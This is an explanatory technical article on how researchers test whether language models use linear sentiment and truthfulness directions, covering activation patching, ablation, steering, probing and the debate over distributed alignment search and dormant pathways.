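# Intervention evidence for sentiment and truthfulness directions in language models

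## How adding or removing a direction tests what a model uses

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, from which researchers can recover a good deal about the sentence. Whether a text is positive or negative and whether a statement is true or false each seem to be represented along a single direction in the activations, so how far an activation lies along that direction roughly separates the two classes.

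Being able to read a property from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. To test this, researchers edit the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes. They add a multiple of the direction, remove the part of the activation that lies along it, or replace that part with the one from another text. These experiments can support the claim that the direction is enough to produce a behaviour (sufficiency) or that the behaviour depends on it (necessity).

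### Tokens, layers and logits

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each one into a vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, it holds 4,096 numbers per token.

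Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and small networks called MLPs, which transform the vector at a single position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. An edit at one layer and position can therefore affect only later layers, at the same position or later ones. The same direction may matter a great deal at one layer and position but not at all at another.

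Most of the experiments summarize the output as a single number, usually the logit difference, such as the logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to the alternatives. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, each one tends to shift the logit difference by a fixed amount. In contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

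### Finding a direction

For sentiment, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, filled a template of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with positive or negative words and recorded the residual stream at the adjective. Several simple methods turn such a collection into a direction:

- Difference in means takes the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones.
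- Logistic regression looks for weights w such that 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)) comes close to 1 for positive activations x and close to 0 for negative ones. The direction is w, scaled to length 1.
- K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without seeing any labels and takes the line from one cluster's centre to the other's. Labels come in only afterwards, to say which end is positive.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, difference in means and logistic regression gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles). The difference-in-means direction had a similarity of 0.83 with the K-means direction and about 0.01 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues interpret the methods' results as noisy estimates of one underlying direction.

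Truth poses an extra problem because researchers may lack reliable labels, or may want to avoid training a classifier on human opinion about what is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which uses pairs of statements instead of labels. The method turns each yes-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". Exactly one of the two is true, but no label marks which one.

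The two sets of activations differ in an uninteresting way as well, because one set ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Burns and colleagues therefore subtract each set's own average. They then train a linear map with a sigmoid on top, which gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ that the "No" text is. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

- consistency: (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1;
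- confidence: min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is zero when one of them is 0.

Without the confidence term, a map that outputs 0.5 for every text would be perfectly consistent. Even with both terms, swapping the true and false labels leaves the loss unchanged, so Burns and colleagues evaluated the method using whichever labelling scored higher. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, it reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Some truth-like feature can therefore be found without supervision. But the experiment only read this feature from the models' activations and did not test whether their outputs depend on the direction it found.

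### Why accurate decoding does not show use

A probe is a classifier fitted to a model's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and revealed many kinds of information in activations. Some of these results were weak evidence, because a probe can memorise which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they assign random labels to words and see whether the probe does just as well. The harder problem, according to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is that a probe can find real information that the model never uses. Elazar and colleagues addressed this problem in 2021 by removing the directions a probe had found and measuring how the model's performance changed.

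In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted directions for the birth year of famous people to Llama-2-7B's activations on 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19". They then swapped the component along each direction between two people and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the other person's. Ordinary least squares decoded the year most accurately, but swapping along its direction left the squared error against the other person's decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, decoded less accurately but cut the error to 7.1. Distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction for its effect on the output, decoded least accurately and cut the error to 6.4.

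The reason is a short piece of algebra. Take any principal component of the activations, meaning one of the axes along which they vary across the dataset. With n examples, the probe's weight on that axis is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance along the axis + λ/n).

Without a penalty on its weights, a probe can give a very large weight to an axis along which the activations hardly vary. For example, an axis with a label covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.00001 gets a weight of 100, while one with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 2 gets 0.5. The probe then points almost entirely along the low-variance axis. Two inputs have nearly the same value on that axis, so swapping their values changes very little.

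This is mildly good news for sentiment and truth. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances alone, and for a label with two values that is precisely the difference-in-means direction. It cannot fall into the quiet-axis trap. (It need not be the best direction either: Emneby and colleagues found that the causal effect rises with λ up to a point and then falls.)

A truth probe shows a milder version of the gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-2-9B judge statements under an instruction to answer wrongly. They split its activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an activation as a sum of many narrow features. They then ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. Only about 12% of the top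 features appeared in both lists. Removing these shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, while removing an equal number of probe-only features flipped 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they repeated the test over five resamples of the data, the difference between shared and probe-only features persisted but shrank to 10.5% against 5.9%. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar lack of overlap in two smaller models.

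*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that how easily a probe can decode information may not match how much the model uses it. In vision models that count objects, it describes late-layer positions where a probe easily decodes the count but patching has little effect. It also describes early-layer positions that drive the prediction even though the probe decodes the count poorly there.

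Decoding is still a useful guide to which directions to test. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found that simple measures of how well two classes separate correlate strongly with how well steering works, even after they controlled for layer and dataset. Researchers still have to intervene on a well-separated direction to test whether the model uses it.

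### Adding, removing and swapping

Let x be an activation and d a direction of length 1. The component of x along d is the dot product d·x. Every operation in this section changes this component and leaves the part of x perpendicular to d unchanged. For example, if x = (5, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the component is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3.

| Operation | Formula for the new activation | Setting in the example | Result | New component |
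|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (steering) | x + αd | α = 2 | (6.2, 1.6) | 5 |
| Zero ablation | x − (d·x)d | none | (3.2, −2.4) | 0 |
| Mean ablation | x + (m − d·x)d | dataset average m = 1 | (3.8, −1.6) | 1 |
| Directional patching | x + (s − d·x)d | value s = −3 from another input | (1.4, −4.8) | −3 |

The patching row is (5, 0) + (−3 − 3) × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, −4.8). Both ablations work the same way as patching, but use a constant instead of another input's value.

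Adding a direction d shifts every input's activation by the same amount, so a positive and a negative review that differed by 6 along d still differ by 6 afterwards, and the information along d is preserved. Ablation gives every input the same value along d, which removes that information at the layer and position where it is applied. Addition can therefore provide evidence about whether the direction is sufficient, but no direct evidence about whether it is necessary.

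Zero ablation and mean ablation remove the same information, but zero ablation can leave a more unusual activation. Suppose false statements have values around 10 along some direction and true statements have values around 14. Mean ablation would set the value to about 12, between the two groups, while zero ablation would set it to 0, far below the value for any false statement the model has processed. A change in output after zero ablation might then reflect an extreme "false" signal, or a general disruption of the model's processing, more than the absence of information. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

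Addition has the same problem with its coefficient α, since a push of 2 can be large in one model and trivial in another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore expresses the push as a fraction of the activation's length. In the example, x has length 5, so adding 2d is a push of 40%. Patching at least keeps the component within the values that real inputs produce, but combining it with the rest of x may still give an activation that no real text would produce.

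### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour to the extent that setting its value, with the rest of the input unchanged, produces the output that goes with that value. It is necessary to the extent that removing the information along it stops the model from doing what it otherwise does. An effect is specific to the extent that it depends on this concept's direction, and would not also result from changing a correlated feature or from any other change of similar size. All three properties are relative to a model, task, layer and token position, so a claim such as "the truth direction is necessary" is incomplete unless it specifies them.

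Changing a direction can be sufficient to flip a model's answer even when the direction isn't necessary for that answer. This can happen in a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose the model has two internal numbers, a and b, which are both +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, and it answers by the sign of a + b.

On a positive text, the score is 2. Removing a by setting it to 0 lowers the score to 1, so the answer is still "positive". On a negative text, the score is −2, and adding 3 to a raises it to 1, which flips the answer. Hence a is sufficient to produce the positive answer but not necessary for it. A researcher who counted correct answers would find no change after removing a, while one who measured the score, the counterpart of a logit difference, would find that it had halved.

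The result also depends on the size of the change. Adding 3 moved a to 2, a value that no text produces. Patching in +1, the value from a real positive text, gives 1 − 1 = 0, a tie, so a is only half sufficient at natural strength.

Under a different rule, the model answers "positive" only when both a and b are above zero, and the score is the smaller of the two. On a positive text, setting a to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the model no longer answers "positive". On a negative text, raising a to 1, or even to 100, leaves the score at −1 because b is still −1. In this model, a is necessary for the positive answer but not sufficient.

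### Restoring and corrupting activations

Heimersheim and Nanda base their advice on the same distinction, whether the patch covers whole layers, single attention heads or finer parts. A researcher picks a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests which activations suffice to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests which are necessary to maintain it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses both methods and warns that zero ablation takes the model outside its normal range by construction.

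If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour (an OR gate), restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still produces it. If the model needs both components (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher who runs only the restoring test or only the corrupting test will therefore miss components in one of these circuits.

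Restoring one component can also recover the answer without revealing the earlier components that helped produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron maps the combination to "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, since the neuron's clean value already includes the head's effect. Flipping the answer by changing a direction in a late layer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the direction there may carry little besides the answer the model has already computed.

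The choice of prompts also determines what the experiment tests. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" identifies activations that distinguish the two landmarks. It does not identify activations that represent what the prompts share, such as the need for a location to complete them. Similarly, in a sentiment experiment, swapping activations between two film reviews that differ only in their adjectives tests the effect of that difference.

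For two-sided concepts such as sentiment and truth, the corrupted input usually belongs to the opposite class, so swapping in its value changes the score more than removing the information does. If the toy model gives *a* double weight, the score is 2*a* + *b*, and a positive text scores 3. Swapping in *a* = −1 lowers the score to −1 and flips the answer, while removing *a* lowers it to 1 and leaves the answer unchanged. A successful swap therefore shows that the direction is sufficient to change the answer, here even at natural strength, but only an ablation tests whether the model would fail without the direction.

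Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They sort claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?), and counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Patching, they argue, estimates the average effect of an intervention. It can show that a component is sufficient to control a behaviour, but not that it is necessary or the only such component, because other pathways might work equally well. They regard necessity as a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of what stays fixed when the component is removed. They also compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that about half can be read as stronger than the evidence.

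The counterfactual may be easier to reach than this suggests, because a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without the component, which nobody can do with a patient in a drug trial. But the researcher still has to decide what value should replace the component's, and later layers may compensate for the loss (self-repair). Two sensible ablations can give different results on the same prompt, so a claim that a component is necessary has to specify the ablation used. Joshi and colleagues themselves recommend Heimersheim and Nanda's pair of tests as a practical step.

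*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) ran both tests example by example on models that take images as well as text. In one task, Qwen3-VL-8B was shown a national flag and had to name the country's capital. Huang and Wang edited the parts of its activations associated with the country, using a run on a plain grey image as the corrupted run. Restoring those parts in the grey-image run was sufficient to recover about 85% of the correct answers, but the same parts were necessary for the original answer in only 15% of cases. Across nine models from three families, necessity fell as model size increased. These figures do not carry over to a single sentiment or truth direction, because the edits used sets of up to 35 directions per concept, but the gap is a good reason not to infer necessity from sufficiency, or the reverse.

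### Controls for specificity

An intervention can also appear to work because it damages the model. A model run on a corrupted prompt tends to be confident in the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that any edit that damages the model and pushes its output towards a uniform guess will lower the wrong answer's logit and so improve the logit difference. They advise checking the logits of the correct and wrong answers separately.

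The other standard precaution is to test comparison directions. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* sets three conditions for a direction that is supposed to favour a target concept over a control concept. Adding the direction must raise the log-probability of the target relative to the control, adding the control's direction must have the opposite effect, and adding random directions must do neither.

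Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, define all three properties in this operational way and state explicitly that they do not mean logical sufficiency or necessity. They selected features associated with correct mathematical reasoning in English. Suppressing these features lowered Gemma-2-9B's English score on a mathematics benchmark from 56.9% to between 50.2 and 54.0%, depending on the language pair used for selection. Suppressing random features also lowered it, to around 55%, so part of the drop was not specific to the selected features. Activating the selected features raised the Vietnamese score from 48.2 to 51.8%, which would have looked like evidence of sufficiency if activating random features had not raised it to 52.3%.

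## Swapping and adding a sentiment direction

### The sentiment neuron

Researchers edited a language model's sentiment before the transformer existed. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network reads one byte at a time and keeps a running summary of the text in 4,096 units. They then fitted a sentiment classifier to those units, with a penalty that favours using few of them, and one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB), compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

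To see whether the unit affected what the network wrote, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at +1 or −1 at every step and let the network generate reviews. At +1, the samples are mostly praise ("Best hammock ever!"). At −1, they all contain complaints, but some also contain praise. One begins "Great little item" and then has a complaint about attaching it to a crib. They suggest this may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

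This is fairly loose evidence of sufficiency, because Radford and colleagues printed only a handful of samples and did not count how often they had the intended sentiment. Holding the value constant is also unnatural, because it keeps changing in ordinary text. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, a post about the same network, describes a sentence in which the value drops after the word "lost" and drops further at the end, after words with no sentiment of their own.

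A unit is one coordinate of the activation, so setting it to a fixed value changes the activation along one direction. In a transformer's residual stream, there is no special reason to expect a concept to line up with a single coordinate. The sentiment directions that researchers later found there are spread over many coordinates, so they had to find the direction before they could edit it.

### The models and the test texts

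In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024; preprint 2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues swapped and added a sentiment direction in transformers. Most of their experiments used models from the open GPT-2 and Pythia families, with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They repeated some of the experiments on Gemma, Qwen, StableLM and Mistral models.

Their simplest texts are toy film reviews. Each fills a template with an adjective and a verb, either both positive or both negative, and ends with "Conclusion: This movie is", so the model has to supply the next word. They used 55 of the 85 adjectives to find directions and the other 30 to test them. The score is the average logit difference between several positive words like "great" and negative words like "terrible".

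The mood stories are harder because the model has to keep track of who likes what. For example, one character loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text stops at "Jack feels very", where the model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous". Tigges and colleagues used these stories mainly to study where a model stores sentiment.

The real text came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people labelled the sentiment of every phrase.

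The sentiment directions reflect a word's context as well as its dictionary meaning. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" start out negative in GPT-2 small and turn positive after a few layers. Across 27 such negated examples, the value along the K-means direction changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 96% of cases.

The evidence that different methods find the same sentiment direction is weaker outside the GPT-2 and Pythia families. In the first layer of Pythia-2.8b, the DAS direction has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the K-means direction and 0.86 with the difference-in-means direction. In StableLM-3B, the similarity between the DAS and K-means directions is 0.30, and in Gemma-2B, the similarity between the K-means and logistic regression directions is 0.46. These figures are still far above those for random directions.

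### How distributed alignment search finds a direction

K-means, difference in means and logistic regression all work from recorded activations and never take the model's output into account. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, optimises the output directly. For the toy reviews it goes as follows:

1. Start with any direction θ of length 1.
2. Run the model on a positive review and on a negative one, and record the residual stream at the adjective in a chosen layer.
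3. Patch along θ in both directions: run the positive review again with the negative review's value, and the negative review with the positive one's.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and score the output by the logit of the answer that fits the borrowed value minus the logit of the other answer.
5. Calculate which small rotation of θ would raise the score, rotate it that way, and repeat over many pairs.

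Only θ changes during training, and the model's own weights stay fixed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that gradient descent avoids testing many candidate locations one by one, which takes a lot of computation. The method extends to several dimensions by learning a rotation of the whole activation space and swapping the first two, three or more of the rotated coordinates.

DAS searches for the direction that changes the output most when swapped. A successful swap on its training prompts would therefore be weak evidence, and the direction needs to be tested on texts DAS has not seen.

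### What happened when sentiment values were swapped

Tigges and colleagues tested each direction in Pythia-1.4b by directional patching. In the toy reviews, they swapped the component at both the adjective and the verb, using adjectives held back from training. None of the directions had been fitted on verbs. They then applied the same directions, fitted on the toy reviews, to SST. The table combines the published results with two rows that appear only in their 2023 preprint, one for difference in means and one for the first principal component (the axis along which the activations vary most).

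| Direction | Toy reviews: change in logit difference | Toy reviews: answers flipped | SST: change in logit difference | SST: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, one dimension | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 110.4% | 95.5% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 110.2% | 95.5% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
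| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

A change of 100% means that the logit difference has reversed its sign and kept its size, so a change of 50% produces a tie. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in favour of "Positive". A change of 22.1%, the K-means average on SST, reduces it to 4 − 0.221 × 8 ≈ 2.2, so the model still answers "Positive". This is why K-means can shift SST outputs by that much on average while flipping only one answer in seven.

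The toy percentages are less precise than they look. Every flip rate in that column is a multiple of 1/22, which suggests the test used 22 prompts or a small multiple of 22. If it used 22, logistic regression and K-means differ by three prompts.

SST needed more preparation because real phrases do not come in matched pairs. Tigges and colleagues reduced the labels to positive and negative, took the unique phrases from the test portion, and kept only those that Pythia-1.4b already classified correctly, which removed 17% of them. They then paired phrases with the same number of tokens, which gave 460 pairs. They put each phrase into a frame ending in "Review Sentiment:" and used the logit difference between "Positive" and "Negative" as the score.

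Keeping only the correctly classified phrases makes sense because an answer that is already wrong cannot flip in the intended way. But the 53.5% then applies only to text whose sentiment the model classifies correctly. The direction may matter less for irony and faint praise, which a small model tends to get wrong.

Matching phrases by length is a cruder fix. If the sentiment word is third in one phrase and sixth in the other, swapping at the third position copies in the value from a neutral word. This probably lowers the flip rate, so the direction may control more of the answer than 53.5% suggests.

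The choice of layer biases the results in the other direction. Tigges and colleagues report each method's best result across layers, and the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the true effect. The random direction was also reported at its best layer and still flipped almost nothing, so selection cannot explain the whole effect, though it may inflate the exact figures.

The best layer tends to be near the middle of the model when the directions are tested on SST. Tigges and colleagues point out that if the directions reflected only the word embeddings, swaps should work best in the first or last layer.

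### What a swap proves

When a toy review calls a film horrible, the swap replaces the activation's value along one direction at that word with the value from a positive review. The rest of the activation stays the same, including whatever distinguishes "horrible" from "dismal". Pythia-1.4b then completes the sentence as if the reviewer had liked the film, so changing the value along this one direction can be enough to change the model's answer.

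That makes the DAS direction sufficient for flipping the answer on the toy reviews, and sufficient about half the time on SST. The value comes from a real text, so the result doesn't depend on an exaggerated push. (To test necessity, Tigges and colleagues separately removed the direction from whole SST and IMDB reviews, and accuracy fell sharply.)

### Adding the direction during generation

Tigges and colleagues also tested adding the sentiment direction in GPT-2 small. They prompted the model with the start of a very positive movie review, ending at "I thought the movie was just very", and added a negative multiple of the direction to the first layer's residual stream while the model wrote the rest. GPT-4 classified the completions, which became steadily more negative as the coefficient went from 0 to −20 but remained at least partly coherent.

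They were cautious about this result because adding a large multiple of the direction can take the activations outside the range that the model normally produces. They have some confidence in it because the change was smooth and agrees with the results of the swaps.

The caution is justified. On ordinary web text, values along the K-means direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small run roughly from −4 to 2. If the added vector had length 1, a coefficient of −20 moves the activation by several times the width of that range. The test also uses a single prompt, pushes only one way along the direction, and includes no comparison with a random vector of the same size. It shows that the sentiment direction can steer generated text, which the swaps had not tested, but the swaps are much better evidence that ordinary values along the direction matter.

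### The dormant-pathway objection

The most serious doubt about the DAS figures concerns the way DAS finds its direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping along one direction can change a model's output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. (Nanda co-wrote both this objection and the sentiment study, and Geiger co-wrote the reply to it.)

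They illustrate the problem with a tiny network. From an input x, it computes three numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and then outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. Here h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ would affect the output but is always 0, so x affects the output only through h₃.

Suppose the network receives the input 1, but we replace the activation's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from the input 5. The component rises from 0.71 to 3.54, which adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5. But h₃, which alone determines the output in a normal run, is still 1. The output changes because the swap uses the variation in h₁ to raise h₂ from 0 to 2.

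A short calculation shows why DAS is drawn to such directions. Let Δ be the difference between the two texts' activations, and let r describe how strongly the output responds to a change in each coordinate. As long as the model behaves roughly linearly, swapping the whole activation changes the output by r·Δ, while swapping along θ changes it by (θ·Δ)(r·θ). DAS makes the second quantity as large as possible. The best θ lies halfway between Δ and r, where the change is

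|Δ| |r| (1 + cos ω) / 2,

with ω the angle between Δ and r. If they are at right angles, swapping the whole activation does nothing, but swapping along the best direction still changes the output by |Δ||r|/2. For h₁ and h₂ in the tiny network, Δ = (4, 0) and r = (0, 2), so the change is 4 × 2/2 = 4, exactly the jump from 1 to 5.

Under the same formula, a DAS swap can score above 100%, which means more than a full reversal. On the toy reviews, swapping along the DAS direction changed the logit difference by 109.8%. A swap that only replaced one sentiment with its opposite should change it by no more than about 100%. Some of the extra effect probably arises because DAS tilts the direction towards whatever changes the output most.

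Makelov and colleagues also found the problem in a real model. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, so the right continuation is "Mary". They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name came first, then measured the share of the logit difference between the names that a swap removed, where 100% means a tie. In an MLP that earlier research had found unimportant for the task, swapping along the DAS direction removed 46.7%. Without the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the swap removed only 13.5%. Swapping the MLP's whole activation gave −8%, slightly increasing the model's preference for "Mary".

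A direction inside an MLP can easily vary between texts without affecting the model's output. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden activations, which it maps to 768 numbers before adding them to the residual stream. Changes along at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on later computation.

In the residual stream, by contrast, the DAS direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, or 127.5% without the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads ignore. Swapping the whole activation removed 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion because everything the model computes at a token position passes through it, so the output of earlier components cannot bypass the edit. Tigges and colleagues made their sentiment swaps in the residual stream, so the illusion is less likely to explain their results.

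### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue more broadly that real activations vary along some directions that have no effect on the output of later weights, and that a faithful direction can have components along them. A test that removes those components will therefore also penalise directions that the model uses.

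The attempt to show this in the tiny network uses the direction (0, 0, 1), which is h₃. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping the component along this new direction from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction, h₃, fails the test.

However, the result depends on whether the shortened vector is rescaled. Its length is only 0.45, so swapping along it without rescaling weakens the effect. When it is rescaled to length 1, the swap gives 5 and the genuine direction passes the test. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because the network has a single output and every direction that affects it has the same relevant part, (0, 2, 1)/√5. The tiny network shows how a dormant pathway can arise, but it is too small for this test to tell the two directions apart.

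Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against the evidence from GPT-2. Swapping along the suspicious direction removed nearly half of the logit difference but changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and note that in their own work the answer changes as predicted around 85% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several parts of a model usually contribute to one answer, so a single part that reliably removes half of the logit difference is significant even if the answer rarely changes.

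The sentiment results look solid by Wu and colleagues' standard on the toy reviews and respectable on SST, where 53.5% of answers flipped. But neither a high flip rate nor success on new kinds of text rules out a dormant pathway. When Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names and sentence templates, the one suspected of using a dormant pathway still worked.

### What the unoptimised directions add

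The weaker rows of the table are more useful here than the strongest one. Suppose θ is the difference-in-means direction, and Δ̄ is the average difference between the two classes. In the linear approximation, swapping along θ has an average effect of r·Δ̄, the same as swapping the whole activation. If swapping the whole activation has no average effect, neither does swapping along θ, so θ cannot activate a dormant pathway in the way a DAS direction can.

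Intervening along this direction flipped 81.8% of the answers in the toy reviews, which is hard to explain unless the model normally uses something along it. This argument holds only for texts like those used to find the direction, and SST phrases are rather different. The average difference between positive and negative adjectives also includes anything else that differs between them, so the result is better evidence that the direction is sufficient to change the answers than that it is specific to sentiment.

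On SST, directions found by methods other than DAS flipped between 12 and 17% of the answers, far more than the 0.6% for a random direction but less than a third of what DAS achieved. DAS may have found the sentiment direction more accurately, perhaps because the other methods had so few adjectives to work with. It may also get some of its effect from a pathway that is normally inactive. The published figures cannot separate these two explanations, and the results table has no row for swapping the whole activation, the comparison that exposed the suspicious direction in GPT-2's MLP. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that DAS can overfit and can push activations outside their normal range, and say they included logistic regression as a sanity check.

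A cautious reading is that real SST text gives solid evidence for a modest effect, and weaker evidence for the large one.

### Is one direction enough across contexts?

On SST, swapping two dimensions instead of one lowered the flip rate from 53.5% to 49.0%, and swapping three lowered it to 39.4%. If sentiment needed several dimensions, the extra ones should have raised the rate. In GPT-2 small, extra dimensions improved the score on the training texts but not on a different set of toy stories, so they seem to have captured peculiarities of the training texts. Even so, Tigges and colleagues suspect that their direction could be split into more specific kinds of sentiment, and they ask whether it is universal or just the main component of several task-specific directions.

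For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Du, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a booking. GPT-4o wrote each version eight ways, once in each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and once for each of four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), for a total of 3,536 texts. The researchers ran these texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models and took the difference between the activations for the positive and negative versions of each event. They averaged these differences over the training events to get a shared sentiment direction.

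The shared direction is very stable. Du and colleagues averaged the differences for held-out events, separately for tones and audiences, and the averages had a median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with the shared direction. But for an individual pair of texts, the direction accounts for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference, so removing it leaves 83 to 91% of the length.

These numbers are compatible, because averaging over many events cancels what is peculiar to each one and leaves what they share. A large remainder in a single pair also may not be sentiment, since the positive and negative versions use different words, which can differ in more than sentiment. Du and colleagues found that the remainder carries more information about tone and audience than it does when they shuffle those labels, so it isn't just noise. Erasing three dimensions associated with tone or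 audience reduced their measures of this structure to between 46 and 64% of the original level, while erasing three random dimensions barely changed them. They erased these dimensions from recorded activations, though, so the result shows where the information is but not whether the models use it.

They tested steering on a running Llama model by adding a tone direction, after removing any part of it that lay along the shared sentiment direction. The prompts requested one tone while the edit pushed towards another. GPT-4o, judging blind, compared the steered text with unsteered text or with text steered along a random direction or towards another tone. It chose the steered text as closer to the target tone in 92.8% of 608 comparisons. The steered text kept the requested positive or negative outcome in 150 of 152 cases. The edit was large, at about 78% of the activation's length if the model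 has 4,096 numbers per token, as Llama models of this size do.

This is good evidence that a model's tone can change while its sentiment stays the same. It is weaker evidence that sentiment needs more than one direction, because the edit changed only tone. Tigges and colleagues swapped values along a sentiment direction in film reviews. Du and colleagues did not do this with the shared direction, so they did not test whether the model's positive or negative answer flips as often in a formal complaint as in a story for children. The direction points the same way across tones and audiences, but nobody has yet shown in this setting that it controls the answer equally well in all of them.

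## Removing the sentiment direction

Swapping values along the sentiment direction can flip a model's answer, but the model might also store sentiment elsewhere and do just as well without that direction. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Pythia-2.8b by removing the direction from the model's activations across whole reviews and counting how many reviews it still classified correctly.

### The experiments on SST and IMDB

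For SST, the researchers appended "Review Sentiment:" to each text and compared the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token. They kept only texts that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, with the answer among its ten most likely next tokens. They then set the component along the DAS direction to its dataset average at every token and in every layer. The logit difference fell by 71%, and accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Doing the same with a small set of random directions changed both measures by less than 1%.

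The IMDB reviews are longer, mostly several sentences each. Tigges and colleagues selected 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews that the model classified correctly. Removing the DAS direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy on these reviews from 100% to 57%. They report the random-direction comparison only for SST.

If the sentiment direction is removed at only one layer, a later layer can read sentiment from the rest of the activation and write it back along the same direction. Removing it at every layer prevents this, although later layers can still use a different direction.

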